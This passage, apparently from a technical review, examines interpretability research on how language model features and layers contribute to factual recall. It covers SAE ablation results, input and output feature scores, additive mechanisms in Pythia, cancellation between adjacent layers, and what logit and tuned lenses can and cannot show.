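| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64k | 4k |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 0.4k | 0.1k |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7k | 1k |

The disruption columns give the total change an ablation causes in logit-lens readouts at later layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features affect the output mostly through the layers after them, while late features shape it directly. In Gemma-2-2B, the drop in logit is 13 to 30 times larger in the latest quarter than in the earliest. In Gemma-3-1B, it is only three or four times larger.

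### Own-word logits, layer counts and activation size

For a "China" feature that fires at "China", the logit columns show how much removing the feature lowers the model's prediction that the next word is "China" again. They don't include the feature's effect on "Beijing" a word later, so they don't measure its contribution to a factual answer. An early China feature could be essential for the answer and still score near zero. The detection method may also select different kinds of feature at different depths, because it looks only at directions. Some early features may fire when the model has just read the word, and some late ones when it is about to produce it.

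The disruption columns have a different problem, because early features have more layers after them to disrupt. If each quarter has six layers, a Gemma-2-2B feature in the earliest quarter has 22.5 later layers on average, and one in the latest quarter has 2.5, nine times fewer. With GemmaScope, total disruption falls by a factor of only about seven. Disruption per later layer is therefore roughly 1,300 for early features and 1,600 for late ones, so it does not decline. It does not decline in either Gemma-3-1B row either. Only the BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B show a per-layer decline, by a factor of about two. These are rough estimates because the table's figures are heavily rounded. Cho and colleagues do not report per-layer figures, which would settle the question.

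The total change summed across logit-lens readouts can also grow without any later layer responding to the removal. An early feature's direction normally stays in the residual stream, so removing it affects every later readout, and the sum counts the same missing direction many times.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used a measure that avoids the counting problem, though for whole layers rather than features. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's output changed relative to its normal size:

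relative change(m) = ‖output(m) normally − output(m) with an earlier layer skipped‖ / ‖output(m) normally‖

The reported value is the largest across tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but affected the model's predictions about as much. This supports the direction of Cho and colleagues' conclusion better than their own totals do. Late layers have fewer layers after them, and those layers also depend on them less.

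In a variant, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens and measured the change at the later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. This fits the evidence that information about a subject reaches the last token in the middle layers. Their main tests used only ten grade-school maths problems, so the exact depth at which skipping a layer stops having much effect may differ when the model recalls facts.

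Activation size could also produce part of the logit pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream vector grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B the vector's length grows from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. If late features are stronger because the whole stream is larger, removing one takes away a longer vector. The larger effect on the output would still be real, but it wouldn't show that late features' directions align more closely with output tokens. Cho and colleagues control for strength when they compare features within a layer, but not when they compare layers. Dividing each Δlogit by the feature's strength would help separate the effect of size from that of direction.

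The pattern is also less general than the table suggests. In Gemma-2-9B, the average loss starts at about 0.2 in the first two layers, falls to around 0.01 in several of the next ten, and reaches 0.62 near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest average loss is 1.83, in layer 1, and some of the smallest losses are in the last layers. A few features account for much of each average. Across all layers of Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the median loss is only 0.0024, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 49.9%.

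Averaging over passages can also hide variation in a single feature's effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes features for static information, such as a factual attribute, from features for context-dependent operations. Removing a static-information feature more often changed the logits in a structured way, although the changes usually varied along several directions. Removing an operation feature had mostly diffuse effects. A mean Δlogit is therefore probably more informative about a Beijing feature than about one that helps the model identify the subject of a question.

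### The same word in different dictionaries

Cho and colleagues also measured how far a token's rank fell after they removed its feature. They applied the logit lens at the same layer and counted the token as recovered if its average rank was no more than twice its earlier value. They kept this limit at 5 or higher so that small changes near the top did not count.

| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant logit loss | Features whose token recovered |
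|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

"Recovered" is slightly misleading because the readout comes from the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer could repair the damage. A high rate means that the token could still be read from the rest of the vector, including other features and the SAE's error. Cho and colleagues call features with a high rate locally redundant.

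A redundant feature can still have a large effect on the logit. The median logit loss in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.37, more than 100 times the median in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, yet 98% of the Llama tokens kept roughly their rank. A token's logit can fall a long way without changing its rank much if it started well above the others. Whether a feature looks necessary can therefore depend on whether a researcher measures the change in logit or in rank.

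LlamaScope's high recovery rates in the table could come from the models rather than from LlamaScope itself, because Cho and colleagues tested it only on the two 8B models and tested the other dictionaries only on Gemma. Their comparisons within one model are better evidence that dictionaries matter. They found 627 cases in which GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a feature for the same token in the same layer of the same model. Removing the BatchTopK feature moved the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope, and caused almost twice as much downstream disruption. The recovery rates were nearly the same, at 68% and 66%.

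In one case, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope dictionary and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK dictionary. The two dictionaries had similar numbers of disrupted later layers for 93% of tokens from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of function words.

The rule that determines which features stay active may contribute to these differences, but it can't explain them alone. GemmaScope uses a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU), while BatchTopK keeps only a limited number of the strongest activations. The difference was reversed in a more controlled test on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, where dictionary size was the same. Features from a threshold SAE had larger effects than features from a TopK SAE, which also limits the number of active features. Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training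 recipe contribute.

Within TopK, the effect of removing a feature depends on how many features can be active per token. Removing a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 when 25 could be active and 0.036 when 100 could. This is likely because each feature has to account for more of the vector when fewer are active. An effect size measured for "the China feature" therefore depends partly on the dictionary, even when the model and prompt are the same.

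### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, draw a related distinction between features that detect something in the input and features that promote something in the output. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list:

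input score = number of top activating tokens on the list / number of top activating tokens

The output score tests whether strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce a token on the list. Arad and colleagues amplify the feature strongly on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary:

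P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P normally

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. One that did, at layer 18 of the 2B model, had "contact" as its top token, and steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

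An early feature can change the output even when its output score is near zero. One that Arad and colleagues tested, at layer 8 of the 2B model, fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly on a prompt beginning "She saw a", the model repeated "school". The feature acted as if the previous word had been "primary", and later layers supplied the usual next word. The output score didn't reflect this effect because "school" was not among the feature's top logit-lens tokens. By contrast, a hair feature at layer 22, with an output score of 0.81, made the model write about a girl's hair.

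A low output score therefore means that the logit lens failed to predict the feature's effect, not that the feature has no effect. The same reasoning applies to the middle layers, where some features may represent intermediate steps, such as California in the question about Kobe Bryant, and have directions that do not match any input or output token. Or the logit lens may be a poor tool for reading those layers.

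*From Input to Output* (2026) offers some evidence that early features have describable effects on the output. It used an AI agent to write explanations of features, then scored how well they described the features' effects on output tokens. The first explanations scored 0.23 for features at layer 0 and 0.47 at layer 24. After the agent revised them, the scores rose to about 0.68 and 0.70. At least part of the initial gap came from how hard the early effects were to describe.

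*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also looks at both roles, but makes its predictions from the weights, without running the model on any text. It predicts which tokens a feature recognises, which tokens it promotes, and how attention in the next layer uses the direction it writes, then checks these predictions by ablation. The prediction about attention covers a downstream route that neither of Arad and colleagues' scores measures, though only for the next layer.

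The output score helps identify features that can steer a model's text towards a chosen concept. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text across all features and 1.1–1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of the gain came from choosing late layers, where the average was already about 0.8, but the score also separated good features from poor ones within those layers. The output score is defined using the same token list, so some of the improvement follows from the test's design. On a separate benchmark for Gemma 2 9B, which also rated fluency and whether the text followed instructions, selecting features by output score raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

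### Why late features can be harder to steer with

If late features promote output tokens more directly, they might be expected to be the easiest to steer with. The experiments by Khan and colleagues found the opposite for refusals. They picked features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that had at least a small effect on the output. They then added each feature's direction to the residual stream with increasing coefficients α, up to 20, and looked for the smallest one that made the model refuse at least 10 percentage points more often:

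α* = smallest α such that refusal rate(α) − refusal rate(0) ≥ 0.10

In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of features at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22 never reached this threshold. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. In Llama 3.1 8B, every feature tested at layers 15 and 23 reached the threshold. Llama is only a weak counterexample because layer 23 is 72% of the way through the model, while the Gemma layers with the highest failure rates were at about 85%. Llama features at layer 23 also needed slightly larger coefficients on average than those at layer 15 (6.7 compared with 6.1).

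Some of the difference from Arad and colleagues' results comes from what each study measured. Promoting "hair" means making one group of related tokens more likely, which a late direction can do through its direct effect. A refusal is a decision about a whole reply, so it may be easier to change while many layers remain to turn a general tendency into suitable words. On this reading, features at layer 20 benefit from downstream effects that features at layer 36 mostly lack. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they examined different features at each layer.

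The experiment's design could also have made the deeper layers look worse. Khan and colleagues used the same coefficients at every layer, although the residual stream grows with depth. Their formula adds α times the feature's direction. If they did nothing else, the added vector would be weaker relative to the stream in later layers, and more failures would be expected there. But they say that the larger stream at layer 24 of the 2B model made the added vector about 2.5 times stronger. The text became incoherent at that layer, so they excluded the layer from their main analysis. If the added vector does grow with the stream, a relatively weaker vector can't explain the failures at layer 36 of the 9B model, but incoherent text might explain some of them. Their refusal detector looked for set phrases, found only 57.5% of the refusals in a check, and was least reliable at the highest coefficients.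 As they suggest, setting the coefficients separately for each layer would make the comparison fairer.

The main finding was that, within a layer, features whose directions lay close to many others in the dictionary usually needed smaller coefficients to steer with. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one also adds about 3 along the other. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than the neighbours of difficult ones. Amplifying one feature can therefore change the output partly through others that point in similar directions.

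## How contributions add up at the last token

When a feature fires at the last token, it directly adds a positive or negative number to the logit of every possible next token. Attention heads and MLPs add to the same logits. The right answer can therefore get the highest logit without any single component favoring it over all other tokens, if different components raise the logits of different groups of tokens and only the right answer is in every group.

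### Five candidates for "The capital city of China is"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that features about China add 2 to the logits of "Beijing", "yuan" and "Mandarin", and that features about capital cities add 2 to the logits of "Beijing", "Paris" and "Tokyo". If these five are the only candidates and all start at 0, the softmax gives:

| Output token | Logit from subject features | Logit from relation features | Probability, subject features only | Probability, relation features only | Probability, both |
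|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | 2 | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| yuan | 2 | 0 | 31% | 4% | 9% |
| Mandarin | 2 | 0 | 31% | 4% | 9% |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 4% | 31% | 9% |
| Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 4% | 31% | 9% |

The subject features alone leave a three-way tie, and so do the relation features. The subject features put "Beijing" ahead of "Paris" and "Tokyo" but not "yuan", while the relation features put it ahead of "yuan" but not "Paris" or "Tokyo". Together, the two groups put "Beijing" 2 ahead of every alternative.

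Without the relation features, increasing the subject features' contribution from 2 to 4 would raise the probability of "Beijing" only from 31% to 33%, because the subject features would add just as much to "yuan" and "Mandarin".

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) argued that language models recall facts through a roughly additive mechanism. The paper calls a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components must each add directly to the correct token's logit, measured relative to the average logit. Second, the components must favour noticeably different sets of tokens, which excludes two copies of the same component. Third, their contributions must reinforce each other on the correct token, even if some components alone would rank another token first.

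Chughtai and colleagues tested this mainly on Pythia-2.8B, the model used in the athlete study, with 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts covered ten relations, including capitals, sports and universities. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it was usually first. For each prompt they also listed other facts about the subject ("Rome" for the Colosseum) and other answers that would fit the relation ("Spain").

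The three-step account of recall has late attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject. To find out what each head extracts, and from where, Chughtai and colleagues split its direct contribution by the token it copies from. In the notation used earlier, with T for the last token and σ for the final rescaling, the part that head h copies from token j and adds to the logit of w is:

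contribution(h, j, w) = weight_h(T, j) · (x(j) W_h) · u(w) / σ

Summing this over the subject's tokens and over the relation's tokens gives two numbers per head. If the average contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times that from the relation's tokens, they called the head a subject head. If the relation's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the subject's, it was a relation head. The rest were mixed heads. They describe the cut-off of ten as somewhat arbitrary.

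Subject heads often add a fact about the subject whether or not the prompt is about that fact. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". Heads L16H20 and L21H9, which copy an athlete's sport in the athlete study, are subject heads for the sport relation. The only sport L22H17 extracts is basketball.

Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as country names, by amounts that barely depend on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues checked this by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects. For sports, the swap did not reduce performance on average. For countries, the average probability of the right answer did not fall either, though its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

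MLPs at the last token have a similar effect. Their summed output raises many answers that fit the relation without favouring the correct one. For several relations, it raises the correct answer less than the other answers.

Mixed heads make both kinds of contribution. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head L22H15 adds 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" from the relation's tokens. From the subject's tokens, it adds 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other token. This brings the totals to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so "basketball" becomes the token this head increases most.

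The highest-ranked wrong answers match what the additive account predicts. For the Colosseum prompt, the model ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Albania" fits only the relation, and "Rome" fits only the subject.

### How much each kind of component contributes

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares cover only contributions in the answer's favor, because they leave out several components that work against it.

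A component can also supply much of the right answer's logit while doing little to separate it from other plausible answers. In the five-token example, the relation features supply half of the logit for "Beijing" but do nothing to separate it from "Paris". Likewise, the 24% that relation heads contribute in Pythia-2.8B mostly helps separate the right answer from tokens of the wrong type.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore also removed each kind of component's direct contribution to the logits. They left the inputs to later layers unchanged, so later layers could not compensate. The table gives the model's loss, a measure of error, and its increase for four of the relations:

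| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Main macronutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, a loss of 1.41 for capitals corresponds to a typical probability of about 24%. Removing the subject heads' direct contributions lowers this probability to about 9%, and removing the relation heads' direct contributions lowers it to about 1%.

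Chughtai and colleagues say each removal does significant harm in every case. That seems too strong for two entries, 17% and 11%. Subject heads may matter little for sports because mixed heads also copy from the athlete's name. Of the ten heads that contribute most for that relation, seven are mixed and only two are subject heads.

The account has only been checked on a small set of facts, most of them with common, clear-cut answers such as countries and sports. Chughtai and colleagues found all three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, but studied those models only briefly. They measured heads and whole MLP layers, each of which can contain many features, so the split into "subject features" and "relation features" in the example above is an extrapolation from their results. The split fits the Kobe Bryant prompt, where ablating either the features for California or those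 for capitals had a large effect. But those effects passed through later layers, so they might not have been additive.

Splitting a head's contribution by token has another weakness, because a token's vector can contain information from earlier tokens. Part of what L22H15 copies from "plays the sport of" depends on the athlete. For Tom Brady, the head adds most to "football" from those tokens. For the baseball player Mike Trout, it adds most to "games", with "baseball" just behind. An earlier head must have copied something about the athlete to those tokens.

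This matters more in Pythia-6.9B, where the relation head L26H6 favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, though it attends only to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head favoured the same set of sports for every athlete. They expect larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms. If so, the clean division in Pythia-2.8B may be partly due to its size.

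### Where addition fails

The final normalisation divides the whole sum by σ, which depends on everything in the vector. Suppose σ is 20% larger than in the example when both groups of features are present. The logit of "Beijing" then falls from 4 to 3.3, the other four logits fall from 2 to 1.7, and the probability of "Beijing" falls from 65% to 57%. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change their order, so this kind of normalisation changes the probabilities but not which token ranks first.

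Attention can also make contributions non-additive. A relation feature at the last token can change a head's query, and so how much the head copies from the subject. The head multiplies the vector it copies by its attention weight, so the relation feature scales the subject's contribution instead of adding to it. Chughtai and colleagues found this in head L17H2, which attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. They found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant for their prompts.

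The contributions would depart most from addition if an MLP responded to a conjunction of features. Suppose a hidden unit at "is" combines the China and capital-city features as the unit in the earlier example combined "Michael" and "Jordan", outputting 0.5 if both features are present and 0 if only one is. If the MLP adds 8 times that output to the logit of "Beijing", the two features together add 4, as in the additive example, but either feature alone adds nothing.

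You can't tell from the model's answers alone which method it uses. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6. Or one circuit could add 1 to "true" for even numbers, another could add 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and "false" could get a constant 1.5. For 4, "true" gets 1, which is less than 1.5, and for 6 it gets 2, which is more. The second method is purely additive up to the logits, but the model answers "true" only if both conditions hold.

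To tell the two apart, an experiment would need four runs: one with both groups of features, one with each group alone, and one with neither. With M for the logit of "Beijing", or for its lead over some other token, the interaction is

I = M(both) − M(subject only) − M(relation only) + M(neither)

| | Neither | Subject only | Relation only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
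| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Some of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The measurement has to use logits. In the additive example, the probability of "Beijing" is 20% with neither group, 31% with either one alone and 65% with both. The same formula applied to these probabilities gives about 24 percentage points, which looks like a conjunction but comes entirely from the softmax.

If I is clearly above zero, a second set of runs can locate the cause. If holding the outputs of later MLPs fixed in all four runs removes the interaction, it came through those MLPs. Holding the attention weights or σ fixed tests the other two explanations in the same way.

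The ablations in Pythia-2.8B removed one kind of component at a time, so they don't measure I. Splitting a logit into contributions doesn't measure it either, because the split works for any transformer. If an MLP computed "Beijing" from a conjunction, its output would appear as one more positive term. The content of the terms is better evidence for addition. If last-token MLPs mainly detected conjunctions, their output should favour the correct answer over others that fit the relation, and in Pythia-2.8B it did not. However, Chughtai and colleagues mostly looked at the sum over all MLP layers, where a few units that respond to conjunctions could be hard to notice.

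Contributions can also add at the last token when earlier layers have computed conjunctions. L16H20 copies the sport from the "Jordan" position, where MLPs produced it in response to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan". The additive account applies to what happens after that, at the last token.

### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

A more recent result complicates how to read the individual terms of the sum. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Let c(ℓ) be the combined output of attention and the MLP in layer ℓ at one token. They computed the cosine similarity

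cos(c(ℓ), c(ℓ+1)) = c(ℓ) · c(ℓ+1) / (‖c(ℓ)‖ ‖c(ℓ+1)‖)

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If layers only added new information or reinforced old information, the average should be zero or positive.

Over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned, so the reversal happens almost entirely in the next layer. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network.

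Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, explains the exceptions. Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B. Two unrelated random vectors of that size would have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero most of the time. Real layer outputs are less varied than random vectors, so the researchers also compared each layer's output with outputs drawn independently from the next layer. In that comparison, a typical reversal was still about three standard deviations from the mean.

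To test whether some third factor affecting both layers caused the negative similarity, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied layer ℓ's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly as it grew and less strongly as it shrank, and the relationship was nearly linear. So the next layer's output does depend on the previous layer's contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, particularly in early layers.

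The reversal is selective, with the later layer cancelling the earlier layer's contribution in some directions and reinforcing it in others. When a layer's input changes by a small amount Δ along certain directions, the layer responds with roughly λΔ, leaving (1 + λ)Δ in the stream. For each of 50 cases of reversal, Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions along which the earlier layer's contribution was largest. The values of λ clustered around −1, which means full cancellation, and around 0.5, which means reinforcement. In 50 cases without reversal, they clustered around 0. These directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so the behaviour of the rest is less clear.

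They suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the unsuitable ones. At the last digits of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the first two. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with their findings that reversals are more common at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and that reversals become more frequent later in a text.

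The terms still sum exactly to the logit when some of them cancel, but cancellation changes what a single term means. Suppose layer 12 adds 2 to the logit for "Beijing" at the last token and layer 13 subtracts 1.5. Someone who reads only layer 12 would overstate its support by a factor of four, while reading only layer 13 might suggest that it contains evidence against "Beijing". Removing layer 12's contribution could lower the final logit by only about 0.5, since layer 13 would then have less to cancel.

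A dictionary trained on one layer has the same problem, because it can't separate features that will last from those that the next layer will remove. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders have an advantage here, because one feature can write both a contribution at one layer and its partial reversal at the next.

It is unclear how much this affects the additive account. The two studies overlap only in GPT-2, where there was no reversal, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia. Their averages also cover ordinary text and the whole activation space, so they don't show whether the next layer cancels support for a factual answer. The concern applies more directly to the feature studies in Gemma and Llama models, though less to features in the last third of those models, where reversal is weaker.

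### The layer where the answer becomes readable

If support builds up over many layers, one can apply a lens after each layer and see when the right token comes out on top. The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding for this. The tuned lens first adjusts the vector with a matrix A and a constant vector b, which are learned separately for each layer:

tuned lens(x(ℓ, t)) = logit lens(A_ℓ x(ℓ, t) + b_ℓ)

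Training sets A and b so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which an answer token became the top prediction, for factual prompts that the model answered correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, this happened around layer 15 on average for single-token answers and around layer 25 for the first token of longer answers. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the figures were about 20 and 25.

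Later tokens of the same answer became the top prediction in earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, this happened around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. If the answer is "New York City", the model has to determine the city before it can output "New", but "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a multi-token answer takes more layers because the model must also anticipate the tokens that follow. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the single-token and multi-token answers belong to different facts. Single-token answers also tend to be more common words, which might be easier to recall. Among facts the models got wrong, multi-token answers didn't need more layers than single-token ones.

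In the first layers, the tuned lens mostly shows common words. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the first layers. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens more, but checked whether its training had biased it towards common words. When they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

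A second study paints a very different picture of when answers appear. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, ran 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, through models from five families. For each question, Gao used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct answer's first token entered the top ten. The table shows the share of questions for which this did not happen at any layer before the last:

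| Model | Correct token not in the top ten before the last layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% |

Gao concludes that factual knowledge is implicit through most of the network and abruptly becomes explicit at the end. A tuned lens gave almost the same share for Qwen2.5-7B (85.7%), so the choice of lens probably doesn't explain the result for that model.

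The larger problem is that Gao's figures combine answers that reach the top ten at the last layer with answers that never reach it. Gao also does not seem to have required the model to give the correct answer, and often it would not have. When the three models that Gao tested on this had to choose among the listed answers, they picked the correct one for only about 19–22% of the questions. A token that the model never predicts will look "late" regardless of how the model processes facts.

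Gao's control task supports the same conclusion. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the share was 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, which can do the task without examples, and 100% in Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, which can't. Gao therefore excluded those two models from the control comparison, but the same objection applies to factual questions that a model can't answer. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the share on TruthfulQA fell from 85.9% to 37.3%, although answers still tended to appear late, at 91% of the model's depth on average.

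The 93.4% for Pythia-6.9B does not contradict the layer 15 that Gupta and colleagues reported for the same model, because they used correct answers, a different lens and different questions. Their figure probably applies better to a simple fact that the model knows, such as the capital of China.

### What a lens can't show about cause

A token's rank can change suddenly even when its logit rises gradually. Suppose "the" has a logit of 5 at every layer, while the logit of "Beijing" is 0 through layer 10 and rises by 0.5 at each layer after that. The two are tied after layer 20, and "Beijing" takes first place at layer 21. A plot of its rank would make layer 21 look like the source of the answer, although that layer added the same 0.5 as each of the ten layers before it. The rank of "Beijing" could also rise with no change in its own logit, if later layers lowered the logits of the tokens ranked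 above it.

Reading the answer at layer 15 doesn't show that the model uses it. Later layers might cancel it and compute the answer again in another way. Results from the tuned lens are also harder to interpret because it is trained to predict the final output by any linear means. If the vector at "is" contained only "China" and "capital city", the learned matrix could in principle turn some of that information into a higher score for "Beijing" before the model itself had done so.

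Failing to read the answer with the lens is equally inconclusive. Early features can affect the output through later layers, and a subject's attributes may be present at the token "China" while the lens is applied at the token "is".

Testing whether the last-token vector causes the model's answer requires changing that vector. Gupta and colleagues took the last-token vector from a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt with options A to D. When they inserted it in early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it in later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened close to the layer that the tuned lens had suggested in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B.

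They did not run this test on the factual prompts. For those, they also measured how often the top token at an intermediate layer matched the final answer, again using the tuned lens. The closest causal evidence for facts comes from Wang and Xu's swaps, in which last-token vectors from layers 15 to 31 carried the answer from one prompt to another. Wang and Xu swapped all these layers together, so the result doesn't show the first layer at which a swap would have been enough.

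## One concept represented at several layers

When Wang and Xu swapped layers 15 to 31, they replaced much of the same information repeatedly, and a count of features can also include the same information more than once. Suppose the dictionaries for layers 3, 8 and 15 each contain a feature that fires on "China". All three features could record a single contribution that an early layer made and the residual stream carried forward, or each could have a different function.

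How to interpret a set of features depends on whether the later ones copy the earlier ones or contribute independently. Suppose an attention head in layer 17 copies information about the country to the last token, and removing any one of the three features lowers the "Beijing" logit by 2. If the later two are copies of the first, each removal blocks the same information at a different point on its way to layer 17, so removing all three also lowers the logit by 2. If the three make independent contributions that add, removing all three lowers it by 6. A list of 30 important features could therefore represent 30 separate contributions, or ten contributions counted three times each.

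Copies also make a feature harder to remove correctly. If the China feature has a strength of 4 and a researcher subtracts the recorded 4 at each of the three layers, the residual stream ends up with −8 along the China direction instead of 0.

### Matching features between layers

The simplest way to pair features from two dictionaries is to compare their directions. With all directions scaled to length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity, and the match in layer B for feature i of layer A is

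match(i) = the j that maximises vᵢ(A) · vⱼ(B)

Two features in one layer can match the same feature in an earlier layer. Suppose layer 3 has features for China and for food, and layer 8 has features for China and for Chinese food. If the Chinese-food feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the layer 3 China feature and 0.5 with the food feature, both layer 8 features match the layer 3 China feature.

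Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, required a one-to-one pairing instead. They looked for the permutation π of the feature indices with the smallest total squared distance:

π = the permutation that minimises Σ (over i) ‖vᵢ(A) − v_π(i)(B)‖²

Minimising the total squared distance between paired features is the same as maximising the sum of their dot products, because ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b and the squared lengths have the same total under any pairing. In the example, this method would pair Chinese food with food. It also gives every feature a partner, even if the feature has no real counterpart.

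Balagansky and colleagues used the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, where a feature fires only above a threshold θᵢ. The thresholds rise with depth as the residual stream's vectors get longer. Before matching features, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction vᵢ by its threshold and divided its strength fᵢ by the same threshold. This leaves the feature's contribution unchanged, since (fᵢ/θᵢ)(θᵢvᵢ) = fᵢvᵢ, but makes the distances between directions reflect the scale at which each feature operates, which improved the matches.

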